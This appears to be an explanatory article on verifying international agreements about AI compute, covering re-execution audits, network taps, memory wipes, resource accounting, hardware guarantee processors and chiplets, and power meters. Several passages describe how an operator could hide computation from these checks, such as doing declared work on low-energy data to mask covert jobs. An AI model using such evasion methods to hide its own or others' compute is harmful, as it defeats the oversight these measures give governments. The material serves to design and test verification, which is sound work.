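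The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must put the matching data into an auditing room inside its own facility. The room's only connections to the outside are controlled one-way links. Inside, at least three separate computers repeat the declared computation, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They compare their results, and only their agreed verdict leaves the room.

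Repeating the computation exactly requires a record of how the prover ran it, including the type of hardware, the software versions, the exact weights and how the prover divided the model among accelerators. Most of these stay the same during normal service. The batch size (the number of requests processed together) changes constantly, but the prover can log it as a single number.

The auditors can use a fast accelerator for this even if they don't trust it. A small trusted computer sends the accelerator the inputs but keeps the claimed output secret, so the accelerator can't copy it. The trusted computer then compares the two results itself.

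If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar method for training, in which the operator sends a full record of the run to a data centre that both sides trust. That data centre can verify almost all of the run's properties, including the training data and the model's design, by repeating parts of it.

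However, re-execution tests only what the operator has declared, so it can't find a job that left no record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* states that taps at the edge of a cluster are meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, not to prevent the work directly. Wipes complement the taps by making it hard to store those results for later. A prover could still run a hidden job between two wipes, but would have trouble getting large results out.

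Cankaya also proposes resource accounting, which compares a data centre's declared work with what its hardware could have done. The auditors would simulate how much memory, bandwidth and computing power the declared jobs needed. If the jobs needed only half of the available computing power, the verifier would want to know what the other half was doing. Memory challenges could help by confirming how much memory was in use. As of June 2026, Cankaya knew of ongoing work on this idea but no published work.

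### Attestation, guarantee processors and power meters

A verifier that could trust the accelerator could learn much more than a memory challenge reveals. The H100 has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses, and PCIe and NVLink traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A trustworthy PCIe count could expose an accelerator streaming a model's weights from host memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that security features built into AI chips would offer the greatest transparency of the methods it compares, but that they face unsolved technical problems and may come from suppliers the verifier distrusts. If existing chips prove insecure, operators may have to replace them.

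Some researchers want to add a separate processor for this purpose. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the processor, the chip and the chip's memory. The guarantee processor can inspect all data and instructions that pass in or out and sign reports about them. Every party has to trust the companies that make the processor and the enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the processor is a single point of failure. It still recommends the design for international verification, but favors the existing counters where operators cooperate with their own government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of such devices as medium and estimates that they are two to five years away.

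In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting the monitor in a small open-source chip, called a guarantee chiplet, underneath the HBM stacks. It would observe memory traffic directly, so it could report what was in memory without relying on timing. It could also record the GPU's instructions and check random samples of the computation. Petrie intends it to work even if the main processor can't be trusted, and its position would make it hard to tamper with. It would presumably miss data that went straight from host memory into the processor's caches without passing through the HBM. The verifier would also need to know that the factory built the chiplet as designed. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), current HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, so the idea requires new hardware.

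A power meter requires no changes to the accelerator. Every operation uses energy, wherever the weights are stored, so a meter can help with the question that memory tests leave open. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that the energy per operation on an A100 ranges from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Operations on zeros also use less energy than operations on varied data. A prover can therefore do its declared work on data that needs little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

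In the study's tests, cheating runs did hidden work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity while using the same total energy as honest runs. The theoretical limit is 116 per cent. The limit exceeds 100 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers of the declared work. The limit falls to 5.9 per cent if the verifier can repeat the declared work at a known clock speed and make several assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the card. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use.

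A meter detects hidden work better when the accelerator is supposed to be idle, because there is no declared work to mask it. The study's formula then gives a limit of about 26 per cent of capacity for hidden operations that use the least energy, which are calculations on zeros and achieve nothing. The limit is about 5 per cent for hidden work that uses as much energy per operation as the language-model layers in the study's tests, whereas the memory test sets no limit of either kind.

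| Method | What it could add to a memory challenge | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor attestation | which software the accelerator loaded | the vendor's keys, the chip and its physical protection |
| Guarantee processor (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*) | signed reports on data and instructions entering or leaving | the processor, its enclosure and their manufacturers |
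| Guarantee chiplet (Petrie) | continuous monitoring of HBM traffic | the chiplet and its manufacturer |
| Power meter (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*) | a rough limit on the number of operations | the meter, and separate proof that the declared work ran |

A memory challenge needs no trusted chip in the accelerator, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* points out that the challenge's probes run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

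### Who has proposed such tests

Monfared and colleagues, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, say that they aren't designing a protocol or a way to enforce compliance, and that how to use their measurements in future governance is an open question. Cankaya, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the larger system as a working draft for others to criticise. Amodo describes its wipes as a first test.

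Neither Monfared and colleagues nor Cankaya names a law, treaty or data-centre operator that uses timed memory challenges. Network taps, by contrast, are already used for other purposes. Cankaya cites the Frankfurt stock exchange, whose operator used 60 devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 American telecommunications providers with equipment for lawful interception.
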